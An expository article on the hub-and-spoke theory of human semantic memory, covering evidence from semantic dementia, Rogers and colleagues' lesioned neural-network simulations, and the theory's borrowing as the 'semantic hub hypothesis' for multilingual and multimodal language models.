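# The hub-and-spoke theory of human semantic memory as a precedent for a semantic hub in language models

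## Semantic memory, hubs and spokes, and layers in a language model

According to the hub-and-spoke theory, the human brain stores general knowledge about how a thing looks, sounds and feels, and what it is called, in separate regions (the spokes), and another region (the hub) joins these into a concept. Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out the theory in 2007 and placed the hub in the front of the temporal lobes. In 2024 a group of computer scientists applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models take in text in many languages, program code, and often images and sound.

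### General knowledge and other kinds of memory

Semantic memory is general knowledge of objects, words, people and facts that a person can use without recalling any particular occasion, such as the knowledge that bells ring. Episodic memory is the memory of events in one's own life, such as hearing the bell that ended a school exam. The psychologist Endel Tulving drew this distinction in 1972, and brain disease sometimes damages semantic memory while largely sparing episodic memory. Bonner and Price (2013), in *Where Is the Anterior Temporal Lobe and What Does It Do?*, point out that people with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that destroys general knowledge, have little trouble with tests of episodic recall.

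Semantic memory is also wider than vocabulary. Much of it shows only in how people use things, such as picking up a knife by the handle. A person can lose one route to this knowledge, such as spoken words, and keep the knowledge itself. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014) describes word deafness, in which patients cannot understand a word they hear but can retrieve everything they know about the thing it names when they read the word or see a picture.

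Lambon Ralph also separates the store of knowledge from semantic control, the processes that select the knowledge a task needs. Someone making a sandwich may use one knife to open a packet, cut bread, spread butter and scoop chutney. When they scoop, the most familiar fact about knives, that they cut, interferes. A patient may therefore fail a test of knowledge because they have lost the knowledge or because they cannot select the part the test requires, and much of the human evidence depends on distinguishing these two failures.

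### Wernicke's bell

A person sees the bell's shape and shine, hears its ring, feels the cold of its metal, and learns through the arm muscles how to swing it to make it sound. The word "bell" comes from other people, first in speech and later in print. These kinds of information travel along different nerve pathways to different parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Yet hearing a ring through a wall is enough to bring to mind the bell's shape, its name, and how to use it.

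The German neurologist Carl Wernicke (1848–1905) used this example to explain how the brain does this. Gage and Hickok (2005) reconstructed his account from his early papers and a 1900 textbook, parts of which they translated. Wernicke held that a sensation leaves a lasting trace in the cells of the sensory region that received it. Traces formed at the same moment become associated, because the fibres between two regions conduct more easily each time both ends are active together. After enough experience with bells, any one trace can activate the others. The concept is this linked set of traces, and it is located only where those traces are.

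Wernicke excluded an object's name from its concept. He argued that a word adds no new quality to the object, so the concept consists only of sensory and motor images, and speech is a separate system connected to it. The later hub-and-spoke theorists, by contrast, counted words among the sources of a concept.

He also saw a problem with his own scheme, which joined two regions through one intermediate cell for every pair of cells that had to communicate. He thought whole memory images would require more of these cells than the brain could supply, so he concluded that some additional mechanism must exist, though he did not say what it was.

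Scholars disagree about how far this anticipates a hub. Gage and Hickok insist that Wernicke never believed in a concept centre, contrary to a view that is still common. In their 2004 paper *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues quote Wernicke on the concept of a rose and read him as allowing for association areas that mediate between the senses, so that damage to those areas would cause a general loss of meaning. Ten years later, Lambon Ralph wrote instead that, for Wernicke and his teacher Theodor Meynert, only damage across the whole brain could disrupt concepts as such. The translated passages fit this later description better, because the cells Wernicke placed between the regions each served a single pair, whereas a hub serves all the regions at once.

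### With and without a hub

The distributed-only view, the modern form of Wernicke's idea, holds that concepts arise from direct links among regions specialised for sight, sound, action and so on, with no common region connecting them. Lambon Ralph counts theories of "embodied cognition", which ground concepts in perception and movement, among its descendants. He grants that brain imaging gives them considerable support, since thinking about how a thing moves, what noise it makes or how one handles it activates the cortex that deals with motion, hearing or action. But this evidence cannot settle whether a hub exists, because the hub-and-spoke theory includes the same specialised regions and predicts the same activity in them.

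Patterson, Nestor and Rogers accepted the view that the pieces of a concept are scattered over sensory and motor areas (the spokes), but disputed its account of how those pieces are connected. Their paper included a drawing of the two positions, which a 2008 post on the blog Talking Brains, *semantics and brain more on atl as hub*, reproduced and explained. According to the post, both halves of the drawing show the scattered pieces, and in the second half a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) coordinates the links between them. The brain has an ATL on each side, and the theory puts the hub in both.

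On the 2007 account, the hub adds a representation of how alike things are in kind, which is often hard to tell from any one sense. It does not store features such as the shape or sound of a bell. A handbell looks more like an upturned wine glass than like the push-button beside a front door, and the movements used to ring the two bells have nothing in common. People still treat both as bells, and when they meet a third kind, they expect it to make a noise when someone operates it. Direct links connect the look of a handbell to its sound, but it is less clear how they would group the handbell with the doorbell.

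Rogers and colleagues had already proposed how a brain could acquire this knowledge. A region connected to many sensory and motor areas learns to translate between them, from appearance to name or from name to appearance. As it learns, it develops internal patterns whose similarities reflect structure across all the senses rather than in any single one. The main question is whether learning needs this intermediate stage or whether a rich enough set of direct links could achieve the same result. Inspecting the concept of a bell can't settle this, so computer simulations have played a large part in the theory from the beginning.

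The two views also imply different effects of brain damage. If concepts are a web of direct links, a lesion (damage to part of the brain) in one place should impair some kinds of knowledge and spare others, and only very widespread damage should impair them all. If everything passes through a hub, damage to that one region should impair knowledge of every kind, whether the examiner tests it with words, pictures, sounds or real objects. Patterson and her co-authors thought semantic dementia fit this second pattern.

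The 2007 paper called the hub "amodal", but Lambon Ralph, like most later writers on the theory, prefers "transmodal". A transmodal region serves all the senses and all forms of response, while an amodal code has a format that belongs to no sense and no language. Bonner and Price use "amodal" to mean roughly what "transmodal" means here, explaining it as the claim that the ATL represents every kind of concept through every kind of input and output. But a region could serve all the senses and still use a code that is biased towards one of them, so evidence that the hub is transmodal is not necessarily evidence that its code is amodal.

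### Where the anterior temporal lobe lies

The temporal lobes run along the lower sides of the brain, roughly from behind the eyes to behind the ears, and the ATL is the front part of each. The temporal pole is at its tip. The ATL, as Bonner and Price describe it, also includes four folds of cortex (gyri) behind the pole: the fusiform and parahippocampal gyri on the underside, and the middle and superior temporal gyri on the outer side. No anatomical boundary separates the ATL from the rest of the lobe.

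Binney and colleagues (2010), in *The Ventral and Inferolateral Aspects of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Are Crucial in Semantic Memory*, admit that many authors, themselves included, had used "ATL" simply for the regions that semantic dementia mainly affects, which cover a large share of the front half of the temporal lobe. If the disease defines the region, then finding damage there in patients with the disease is little help in working out which part of it matters. Bonner and Price add that the ATL contains many areas that differ in cell structure and connections, and they think it unlikely that all of these have the same function.

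### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model predicts how a text continues. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for readers without a technical background. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

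Every layer revises every vector in two steps. The first, called attention, adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, but never from later ones. The second uses a small network called a multilayer perceptron to process each position separately. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the sentence "The church bell began to", the hidden state at "bell" starts out as little more than a code for that token. By the middle of the stack it can also reflect that this is a church bell, but it cannot reflect "began", which comes later. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It adds one token, perhaps "ring", to the text and runs again to produce the next.

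Engineers fix the number of layers and the length of the vectors, but they do not assign any layer a task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If a language model has anything like a semantic hub, training produced it, and researchers have to find it by examining hidden states.

Images can enter such a model in two main ways. In the older design, engineers connect a finished language model to an encoder, an image network trained separately on pictures. An adapter, usually a small network, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take in alongside those for words. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, works this way. In the other design, the model learns from text and images together from the start, and it may receive the images in fairly raw form. *Scaling Laws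 for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) describes models that cut an image into patches and use one linear step to turn each patch into a vector of the same length as a text token's.

The order of training matters for claims about a shared space. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, argues that the older design, which trains on language first, forces visual information to conform to a space that language has already shaped, while joint training lets the two develop together. It also reports that the field is shifting towards joint training. A jointly trained model can still use a ready-made encoder, as the paper's standard model does to turn each picture into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. A variant without the encoder receives 256 patches of raw pixels instead.

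Papers use the usual labels for these designs inconsistently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls the adapter design "late fusion", while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA, an adapter model, as "early fusion" and reserves "native fusion" for joint training. It is safer to classify each model by whether it had learned language before it was trained on images.

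### One name for two hubs

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model represents inputs with the same meaning similarly in its middle layers, whatever their language or modality. If one type of data, usually English text, dominated training, they expect these shared representations to lie close to words of that type. They took the name from the brain theory, citing the 2007 paper. The models they examined include LLaVA and Chameleon, the latter trained on text and images together.

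The hub hypothesis has a different rival in each field, so the borrowing is looser than the name suggests. Neuropsychologists on both sides agree that sight, sound and action have their own brain regions, but they disagree about whether those regions connect through a common one. In a language model, all data passes through the same layers. Wu and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with the alternative that the model keeps each type of data in its own part of the space of hidden states. A Chinese sentence and its English translation would then pass through the same layers, but their hidden states would not be close to each other.

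Whether the human theory is a useful precedent depends on what each hub contains and how it is connected. Patterson and her co-authors proposed that the brain's hub contains relations of similarity with no features of their own. A language model's hub might contain the same kind of relations, or it might still reflect English text. The ATL exchanges signals with the spokes in both directions, while a language model passes its hidden states up through the layers in a fixed order. The theory of the human hub grew out of what patients lose when disease destroys it, so it also matters what a model would lose if someone damaged the layers where its hub is supposed to be.

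## Semantic dementia and the argument for a shared store of meaning

The case for a semantic hub in humans began with a few patients who had forgotten what things were. Around 1970, the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave one of them a routine test at the National Hospital in London, in which patients say what is missing from a picture. Shown the easiest picture, a pig without a tail, the man said that the dog had no tail. When Warrington questioned this, he apologised and said that the cat had no tail. She recalled in a 2008 interview, *Today's Neuroscience, Tomorrow's History*, that he did not know one animal from another.

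In *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory*, Warrington (1975) described three such patients, including this man, whom she called A.B. She chose them because they could not recognise common objects, and she ruled out poor perception, general intellectual decline and a speech disorder as the cause. They had trouble with words as well as pictures. They also lost specific knowledge more readily than general knowledge, so a patient might know that a picture showed an animal without knowing which animal.

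Their memory for events was much better. In the interview, Warrington illustrates the difference with the questions "What is a daffodil?" and "Have you ever grown daffodils?" Someone with amnesia can answer the first but not the second. Her patients could not say what a daffodil was, so they could not say whether they had grown any.

Doctors at the time could only call the illness a dementia of unknown origin. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, thinks all three patients probably had semantic dementia, a name that dates from 1989. Warrington took the cases as tentative evidence for separate stores of visual and verbal knowledge, which is close to the opposite of a shared hub.

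### What the disease destroys and what it spares

People with semantic dementia speak fluently and grammatically but lose the meanings of nouns and verbs. A patient asked in the clinic how their comprehension is may reply "What's comprehension?" (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024, *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*). The loss extends beyond words. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2026) gives the example of a person who can neither name an orange nor work out that it needs peeling.

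Other abilities survive well. Rogers and colleagues list normal visual perception, good recognition memory, and a sound sense of place and time. The contrast is clearest in the individual scores of 14 patients, which Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2006) published in *"Presemantic" Cognition in Semantic Dementia*. The most severely affected patient, a 71-year-old woman known as J.G., could name only 2 of 64 drawings of familiar objects. When she heard a name and had to pick the matching picture from ten of the same kind, she got 8 out of 64 right, and guessing would have given her about 6. Healthy people make almost no mistakes on either test. Yet J.G. scored 34 out of 36 both for copying a complicated abstract figure and on a test of reasoning with patterns. Two of the 14 patients did poorly on the reasoning test, but they did not have the worst semantic loss.

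In semantic dementia, the brain shrinks (atrophies) most in the ATLs. Anand and her colleagues compared brain scans of 11 patients with those of 14 healthy people of similar age. The patients had lost tissue in both temporal lobes, over a volume about twice as large on the left as on the right. The loss was greatest at the temporal pole and lessened towards the back of the lobe. As the disease advances, the less affected side deteriorates too, and the damage spreads backwards along the temporal lobes and forwards into the cortex above the eyes. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (2024) reports that patients with greater tissue loss and lower metabolism in the ATLs have greater semantic impairment.

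Neurologists had missed the importance of this region partly because they learned most of what they knew about language from stroke patients. As Silveri explains, the blood supply to the left temporal pole tends to protect it from strokes.

### Sounds, pictures and drawings

Because patients complain mainly about words, researchers had to find out whether the disease damages knowledge or only vocabulary. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2000), in *Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia*, tested ten patients on recognising sounds and judging which things belong together. Some versions of the tasks used no words. The patients did badly with or without words, and those who did worse on these tasks also did worse on other tests of general knowledge.

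Bozeat and her colleagues also found that a patient who failed on an item in one version of a task tended to fail on the same item in another. Researchers call this item consistency. It matters because a patient with equal scores for words and pictures may have failed on the same ten objects both times or on a different ten each time. Only the first pattern suggests that the patient has lost knowledge of particular objects.

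Naming shows a similar connection. *Broadly speaking* (Hoffman et al., 2014) cites studies in which patients were more likely to name an object if they could define it, and if they could respond correctly to it in nonverbal tests.

Drawings give more detail than right or wrong answers because a patient can get part of an object right. Patterson and her colleagues used a delayed copying task, in which the patient studies a line drawing for about five seconds. The examiner then takes it away, and the patient counts from 1 to 15 before drawing what they saw. Nobody mentions the object's name. The researchers scored only features that every healthy participant had reproduced, and divided these into features that most related objects share, such as a duck's eyes, and distinctive ones, such as a camel's hump.

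The patients left out distinctive features far more often than shared ones. The features they added were usually common among related things, such as an extra pair of legs on a duck. Clumsy drawing or poor sight cannot explain the mistakes, because these patients could copy well with the original in front of them. During the delay, they seem to have relied on what they still knew about animals in general.

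But delayed copying still depends on remembering a picture. Anand and her colleagues removed this complication by asking patients to draw from a spoken name alone. The sound of the word "duck" doesn't indicate what a duck looks like, so the patient has to rely on the word's meaning to draw one. They collected drawings from 19 patients, 12 seen between 2012 and 2019 and 7 between 1993 and 1999. The examiner began with a common animal, such as a dog, and moved on to rarer ones until the patient repeatedly said they did not know what the animal was.

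One patient drew a duck with a beak and two legs, and a year later drew one with four legs and a squarish body. Another drew a horse with a mane, upright ears and a bushy tail. A year later the mane was gone and the tail was a single line. After two years the tail was gone too, and the horse looked much like the same patient's drawing of a cat, though larger. A third patient's drawing of an elephant kept only the trunk. These patients lost their concepts of the animals gradually, and the features that set an animal apart from others tended to go first.

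These findings rest mainly on looking at the drawings. Only three patients drew at three different times, and not all patients drew the same animals. The researchers also scored the drawings and found signs that patients with more tissue in one part of the left temporal lobe drew better, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. The drawings are better evidence of how knowledge fades than of exactly where the brain keeps it.

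### Familiarity, typicality and specificity

Patients lose knowledge in a fairly predictable order, with familiar things lasting longest. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient, J.L., for two years and repeatedly asked him to list animals. He kept saying "cat", "dog" and "horse" as he lost the names of other animals. *Naming in semantic dementia* (1998) also finds that familiarity affects naming, and adds that patients keep words they learned early in life, perhaps because weak activation from meaning is enough to retrieve them. Naming scores therefore partly reflect the patient's history with the word, as well as the state of the concept.

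Typicality, or how closely a thing resembles others of its kind, has a separate effect. A sparrow, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Woollams, Cooper-Pye and colleagues (2008), in *Anomia*, studied naming in 78 patients, a very large group for such a rare disease, and found that they were better at naming typical members of a category. Patterson and her colleagues tested typicality with pairs of drawings, one showing a real object and the other an altered version. A patient shown a normal elephant and one with small ears like a monkey's may choose the small-eared one as real, because most animals have small ears.

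Typical things are often familiar too, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Patterson and her colleagues therefore chose materials that varied in both. Patients usually did well if a word or object was either common or typical, and badly if it was rare and atypical. The same pattern appeared when they read aloud, where a patient may pronounce "sew" as "sue", and even when they chose the real word from a pair such as "khaki" and "kackey". On rare, oddly spelled words, the more severely affected half of the group chose the false spelling more often than they would have by guessing, evidently because they were relying on their knowledge of how English words are normally spelled.

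Patients also lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. When first tested, J.L. scored just within the normal range at listing animals, but he could name almost no breeds of dog. Anand and colleagues recount that his picture naming declined in the same way over four tests in a year and a half. He called an elephant an elephant in the first test, a horse in the next two, and an animal in the last. He called a chicken a chicken in the first two tests, then a bird, then an animal.

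Patterson and her colleagues explain these effects by proposing that the ATLs store patterns of similarity, which help a person treat similar things alike and also tell them apart. As these patterns blur, the person can still treat an elephant as an animal but can no longer tell it from a horse. A later section describes simulations that show how damage to a network can have this effect.

### From the symptoms to a single store

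The argument for a shared store depends on three observations. Patients with semantic dementia have trouble whether a test uses words, pictures, sounds or real objects. They tend to fail on the same items each time, so a patient who cannot name a camel is also likely to draw one badly. The damage is concentrated in the anterior temporal lobes (ATLs). If each modality had its own store, in a different part of the cortex, a disease of one region should not affect them all. The theory's supporters conclude that patients rely on a single store in the ATLs for all these tests, and that the disease is destroying it.

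Each of these observations has exceptions or other possible explanations. Some patients do much better in one modality than another. One of Warrington's patients could not identify a clear picture of a basket, but when asked what a basket was, he said he put his things in it when he went shopping. Other patients recognised the picture but did not understand the word. Warrington took this double dissociation, in which two abilities fail separately in different people, as evidence that visual and verbal knowledge are at least partly independent.

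*Avian agnosia* describes a similar division in S.A., who was a bird expert before developing semantic dementia. Compared with ten other bird experts, S.A. had normal knowledge of birds by sight but impaired knowledge of them by sound. The paper considers whether expertise organises the two kinds of knowledge differently, or whether knowledge of sounds is easier to lose.

Bozeat and her colleagues also found differences between modalities, and they think a single store can produce them. An object's appearance often gives clues to what it is. A person who has never seen a particular bird can guess from its wings that it flies, but the word "bird" gives no such clue to someone who has forgotten it. They argue that sounds are as arbitrary as words. A patient with a weakened store would therefore do better with pictures than with words or sounds, which fits S.A. and the patients who recognise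 a picture but not its name.

This explanation does not work for the man with the basket, who did better with the word. He evidently still knew what baskets were for, so he must have had trouble reaching that knowledge from a picture. The hub-and-spoke theory can account for this as damage to the visual spoke or to its connection with the hub. But the more freely researchers use spokes to explain differences between modalities, the less useful those differences are as evidence about whether there is a hub. Impairment that remains in every modality supports the hub, but such impairment was hard to find in S.A.'s knowledge of birds.

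### Why the same items fail

Item consistency seems to be stronger evidence, but familiarity could produce some of it without a shared store. Suppose a person had separate stores of knowledge for pictures and words, and both preserved knowledge of dogs better than knowledge of rhinoceroses because dogs are more familiar. Even if disease damaged the two stores independently, the person would tend to fail on the rhinoceros in both picture and word tests. Consistency therefore supports a shared store only to the extent that it exceeds what familiarity and similar factors predict.

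There is some reason to think that familiarity alone does not make the same items fail in every modality. Patients with brain damage from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection, have given consistent answers when tested repeatedly in one modality but much less consistent answers between modalities. They too had met some things more often than others, so if familiarity were enough, their answers should have agreed better.

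Consistency also helps to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a person cannot reach. Warrington describes a woman who, after a major stroke, would point correctly to the first object the examiner named but go wrong on the next. When the examiner waited thirty seconds between questions, her score doubled. The rest could not have restored lost knowledge, so she must have had it all along. Stroke patients with poor semantic control can also fail in several modalities, but how well they do depends more on what the task demands. In semantic dementia, a patient who fails on an item in one test usually fails on it again, as one would expect if the knowledge is gone.

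### Whether separate systems could fail together

These symptoms could have more than one cause, since brain damage often affects neighbouring regions that do different jobs. The psychologist Max Coltheart makes a similar argument about reading and about recognising real words and objects. He holds that people can do these things without using meaning, and that patients with semantic dementia who fail at them must therefore have additional damage.

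Patterson and her colleagues tested this with six tasks that many psychologists thought did not need semantic memory: delayed copying, choosing real objects, choosing real words, reading aloud, spelling, and putting verbs into the past tense. Earlier studies had found problems with each task, but mostly in different groups of patients, so nobody knew whether the problems occurred together. Patterson's team gave all six tasks to the same 14 patients. On the rare, atypical items, every patient scored below the normal range on every task, including J.P., the mildest case, who could still name 49 of the 64 drawings.

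The patients with worse semantic memory also did worse on the six tasks. When the researchers combined the patients' scores on the atypical items with a general measure of semantic loss, a single underlying factor accounted for 87% of the variation. On its own, this result could just reflect the stage of the disease, since people in a later stage of a progressive disease tend to do worse on many things. However, J.G. was at the bottom of the group for semantic memory and still did well at copying and reasoning, so the disease does not simply impair every ability together.

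A sceptic would find it harder to explain why patients made the same kind of mistake on all six tasks, treating unusual items as if they were ordinary ones. Different parts of the brain contribute to spelling, picking out a real elephant and drawing a camel from memory, and damage to each part could cause many kinds of error. Patterson and her colleagues ask why, if the problems were unrelated, none of the patients made some other kind of mistake, such as failing equally on typical and atypical words. A weakened shared store that had kept the general pattern but lost the exceptions would explain all six results.

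They also admit that they knew of exceptions. Three people with semantic dementia read irregular words normally, although one of them later developed the usual problem, and one person could still tell real words from false ones. Coltheart argues that a single case like this shows that loss of meaning does not cause the reading problem. Patterson and her colleagues reply that people vary, so in any large group a few will do better than their semantic loss predicts.

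These cases weaken the claim that reading always needs semantic memory. They matter less for the hub theory, because a person could read "sew" correctly through a separate system and still have a single store for knowledge of what sewing is. The theory requires the loss of knowledge across words, pictures and sounds to have a common cause, and the exceptional readers' ability to read such words does not explain that loss.

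Guido Gainotti (2014), in *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?*, questions a different step in the argument. He points out that many researchers had inferred from patients' failures in every modality that the damaged knowledge has an abstract, amodal format. Other theories hold that the brain keeps concepts in the same format in which the senses and the motor system built them. The symptoms alone cannot decide between these views, because a transmodal region need not store knowledge in an amodal format.

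### How far the damage spreads

Anand and her colleagues say the disease is limited to the ATLs until its very late stages. If it reached other regions earlier, some of the losses might come from damage to the spokes. In *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia*, Hoffman, Jones and Lambon Ralph (2012) looked for signs of damage to the hub and to the spokes in 43 sets of picture-naming results.

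They found that at every stage, patients more easily named familiar and typical objects, as well as objects about which people have plenty of sensory and motor knowledge, including how they sound, move and feel and how to handle them. Objects with rich colour and shape had no such advantage, and in the later stages patients were worse at naming them.

Hoffman and his colleagues concluded that the hub is damaged throughout the disease, and that the atrophy later spreads to areas further back in the temporal lobes, which process colour and shape. Damage to visual knowledge alone would not easily explain why familiarity and typicality matter from the start. But the visual effect appeared in a task that begins with a picture, so tests using words or sounds might show a smaller effect.

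The later visual damage might also help to explain why A.B. could define "supplication" beautifully, according to Warrington, but did not know what a carrot was and thought that frogs were things people went and shot. Damage to visual regions would affect knowledge of carrots more than knowledge of supplication, because knowledge of carrots depends heavily on colour and shape. His case is unusual, since most patients with semantic dementia lose abstract concepts too. Warrington explained the difference by proposing that the brain organises abstract and concrete words separately. Her paper described his brain damage as diffuse, which makes it hard to use his case for or against any theory about a single region.

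Even in the early stages, there is some doubt about which part of the temporal lobe matters most. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* (2019) reports that naming and understanding words were closely related to atrophy in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the lobe. It discusses whether to place the hub there, revise the idea of a hub, or drop it. The front of this gyrus is part of the ATL, so the result could mean that the hub is lower down than the temporal pole rather than that there is no hub.

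Silveri supports the theory by pointing out that degenerative diseases spread along networks of connected regions, as misfolded proteins pass from one to the next. Two patients with the same disease therefore have more similar damage than two patients with strokes, and symptoms that keep occurring together are unlikely to do so by accident. But this spread also complicates the evidence, because a scan that shows where tissue has shrunk may not show everywhere that the network has stopped working properly. How well patients understand things depends on both how much of the ATL they have lost and how disconnected its activity has become from that of other regions. Semantic dementia is strong evidence that the ATLs are necessary for general knowledge, but patients alone cannot show how much of the loss comes from damage to the hub rather than to its connections.

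### What happens to numbers

Simple knowledge of numbers largely survives. In the delayed copying task, patients had no trouble counting to 15 and took about as long as healthy people. Many could also repeat a string of eight digits, but this is weaker evidence, because a person can repeat sounds without knowing what they mean.

The theory doesn't obviously explain this exception. If the hub links the parts of every concept, knowledge of numbers should fade along with knowledge of animals and tools. It may last longer because people learn to count early and do it constantly, so familiarity protects it. Or it may depend mainly on the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, which the atrophy largely spares. Being able to count to 15 doesn't favour either explanation, because the sequence is very familiar and people know it by heart. If knowledge of numbers does depend mainly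 on the parietal lobes, the ATLs are a hub for most general knowledge but not all of it.

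## How a network learns a hub, and how damage degrades it

Semantic dementia shows that people need the ATLs for general knowledge, but not why a brain would bring that knowledge together in one region. Hub theorists argue that direct links between the senses are a poor way to learn which things belong together. To test this, they train small artificial neural networks, damage them, and compare the networks' mistakes with those of patients.

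### The pear, the light bulb and the orange

*Controlled Semantic Cognition* uses a pear to show how relying on one sense can mislead. A pear is closer in shape to a light bulb than to an orange, but closer to the orange in taste, smell and feel.

Rogers and colleagues measured how alike two things are by dividing the number of features they share by the total number of distinct features across both. Suppose the pear and the bulb both have a narrow neck and a bulging end, while the orange is ball-shaped. On shape alone, the pear scores 1 with the bulb and 0 with the orange. Now suppose the pear and the orange are also both sweet, juicy and fragrant, contain pips and grow on trees, while the bulb is glassy, shines and gets hot. With these features included, the pear shares two of ten features with the bulb, scoring 0.2, and five of eight with the orange, scoring about 0.6.

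Nobody encounters all of a thing's features at once. In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2021), Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph pointed out that a bird laying an egg is not flying, and that a child may learn that birds have hollow bones only by being told by a teacher. A learner has to combine evidence from separate occasions to treat the thing that flies and the thing that lays eggs as the same kind of thing.

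Earlier work on neural networks had suggested that a network learns structure that runs across the senses only if information from all of them passes, at some point, through the same units and connections. Learning about eggs then changes the same connections that the network uses for flight. If each pair of senses has its own connections, learning in one pair need not affect the others.

### A middle layer with no preset content

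The network that Rogers and colleagues described in 2004 has two outer layers, one visual and one verbal, and one middle layer. According to Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, the visual layer has 64 units, each standing for a visible feature such as roundness. The verbal layer has 40 units for names and 111 for statements such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". The unit for the statement "has eyes" is separate from the visual unit for eyes, because hearing that something has eyes is different from seeing them.

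The middle, or semantic, layer has 64 hidden units, which receive no direct input from outside the network. These units connect in both directions with each outer layer and also connect with one another. The visual layer has no direct connection to the verbal layer. Nobody decides in advance what any hidden unit should represent.

Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. To show the network a swan, the researchers hold the visual units for a swan's features at 1 and the other visual units at 0. Every other unit then works out its new activation in two steps:

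- x = the sum of (weight × activation of the sending unit) − 2
- new activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The second step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A unit with no input has an x of −2 and an activation of about 0.12. If its weighted inputs add up to 4, x is 2 and the activation rises to about 0.88. All the units update together, which changes their inputs, so they keep updating until the activations stop changing and the network has settled.

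Training finds weights that make the network settle on the right answer. On each trial, the researchers enter an object's name, appearance or verbal description, let activity spread, and then remove the input. Backpropagation, a learning procedure, compares activity in the outer layers with the object's full set of features and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After 400 passes through the training material, every visual and verbal unit was within 0.05 of its correct value.

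Rogers and colleagues trained the network on 48 invented objects, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. They modelled the objects' features on properties that twenty volunteers had listed for 62 things, and on drawings that eight had made of the same things and two more. Animals shared many features with one another, while artefacts (man-made objects) shared few. Fruits formed their own group in the verbal lists but mixed with the artefacts in the drawings, where a pear, for example, resembles a light bulb.

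The trained network's hidden units combined what the objects looked like with what people said about them, and grouped fruits in a way that matched neither source. Fruits formed a separate cluster, closer to the artefacts than to the animals. This is what the theory means by a hub that represents similarity without storing features. No hidden unit stood for pips or sweetness, but the pattern across all 64 units placed fruits near other fruits.

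### Removing connections

To imitate semantic dementia, Rogers and colleagues randomly removed a share of the trained network's connections. Every connection begins or ends at a hidden unit, so all the damage affects the hub. They repeated the removal at least 50 times at each level of severity and averaged the results. In the naming test, they entered an object's visual features and took the most active name unit as the answer. If no name unit's activation rose above 0.5, they counted the trial as no answer.

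| Test | Patients | Damaged network |
|---|---|---|
| Naming drawings | Over 57 sessions with 15 patients, failures to answer increased with severity. Names of related things increased and then declined. Patients rarely confused animals with artefacts. | The same pattern appeared with 10% to 35% of connections gone. |
| Sorting | Twelve patients sorted pictures and eight sorted words. They did better at separating living from man-made things than at finer sorting, and better with pictures than with words. | Both differences appeared. |
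| Choosing which of two pictures matches a word | Two severely affected patients did worst when the wrong picture showed a close relative (a penguin for "duck") and best when it showed something unrelated (a trumpet). | The same order appeared with 20% of connections gone. |
| Drawing from a name or after a delay | Three patients tended to leave out distinctive features and add common ones. They did not leave out more from artefacts than from animals. | The same tendencies appeared, but the network left out more from artefacts. |

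These mistakes result from the way the network settles. Training gives each object a stable state, or attractor, and the network moves towards it from any state nearby. The attractors for a zebra and a horse lie close together because the animals share most of their features. Only a few units, such as the one for stripes, distinguish the two, and these become active only when the hidden pattern is very close to the zebra's. If damage shifts the pattern a little, the stripes unit no longer becomes active. The remaining features fit a horse, so the two-way connections pull the hidden layer into the horse's attractor, and the network produces the name "horse".

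Heavier damage merges the attractors of many animals into one. The network can then no longer name any particular animal, though it sometimes still produces "animal". This is why wrong but related names first increase and then give way to no response. The network retains the knowledge that something is alive for longer because that answer is correct for a wide range of hidden patterns, so a pattern has to move a long way before the network gets it wrong.

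The network does better with pictures than with words because a picture activates many visual units that each give some indication of what the object is, while a name activates a single arbitrary unit. Bozeat and her colleagues had suggested the same explanation for patients.

Rogers and colleagues also used the network to predict naming errors. Because the network's representations of animals are close together in the hidden layer, damage should more often lead to a wrong name for an animal and to no name for an artefact. The patients' errors followed this pattern.

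A more surprising prediction was that damage should make people mistake fruits for man-made things if fruits lie near artefacts in the hub. The most severely affected patients scored at or below chance when they sorted pictures of fruit and vegetables into living and man-made. Yet they sorted the same pictures almost perfectly when the choices were land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. If damage simply spared general knowledge longer than specific knowledge, they should have done better with the choice between living and man-made. The evidence from the version of the test that used words was weaker, because few severely affected patients took it.

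These comparisons are about the pattern of results, not their exact size. The network also did not include familiarity, which strongly affects how well patients name things. Rogers and colleagues expected that a network trained more often on some objects than on others would show the same effect.

### An attempt to rebuild the network

Guest and Cooper rebuilt the network from its published description, with a new set of objects that had the same statistical structure. The undamaged network performed as well as the original on all four tests. They then simulated 50 patients, removing connections in steps of 10% up to 90%, and repeated every test except matching words to pictures.

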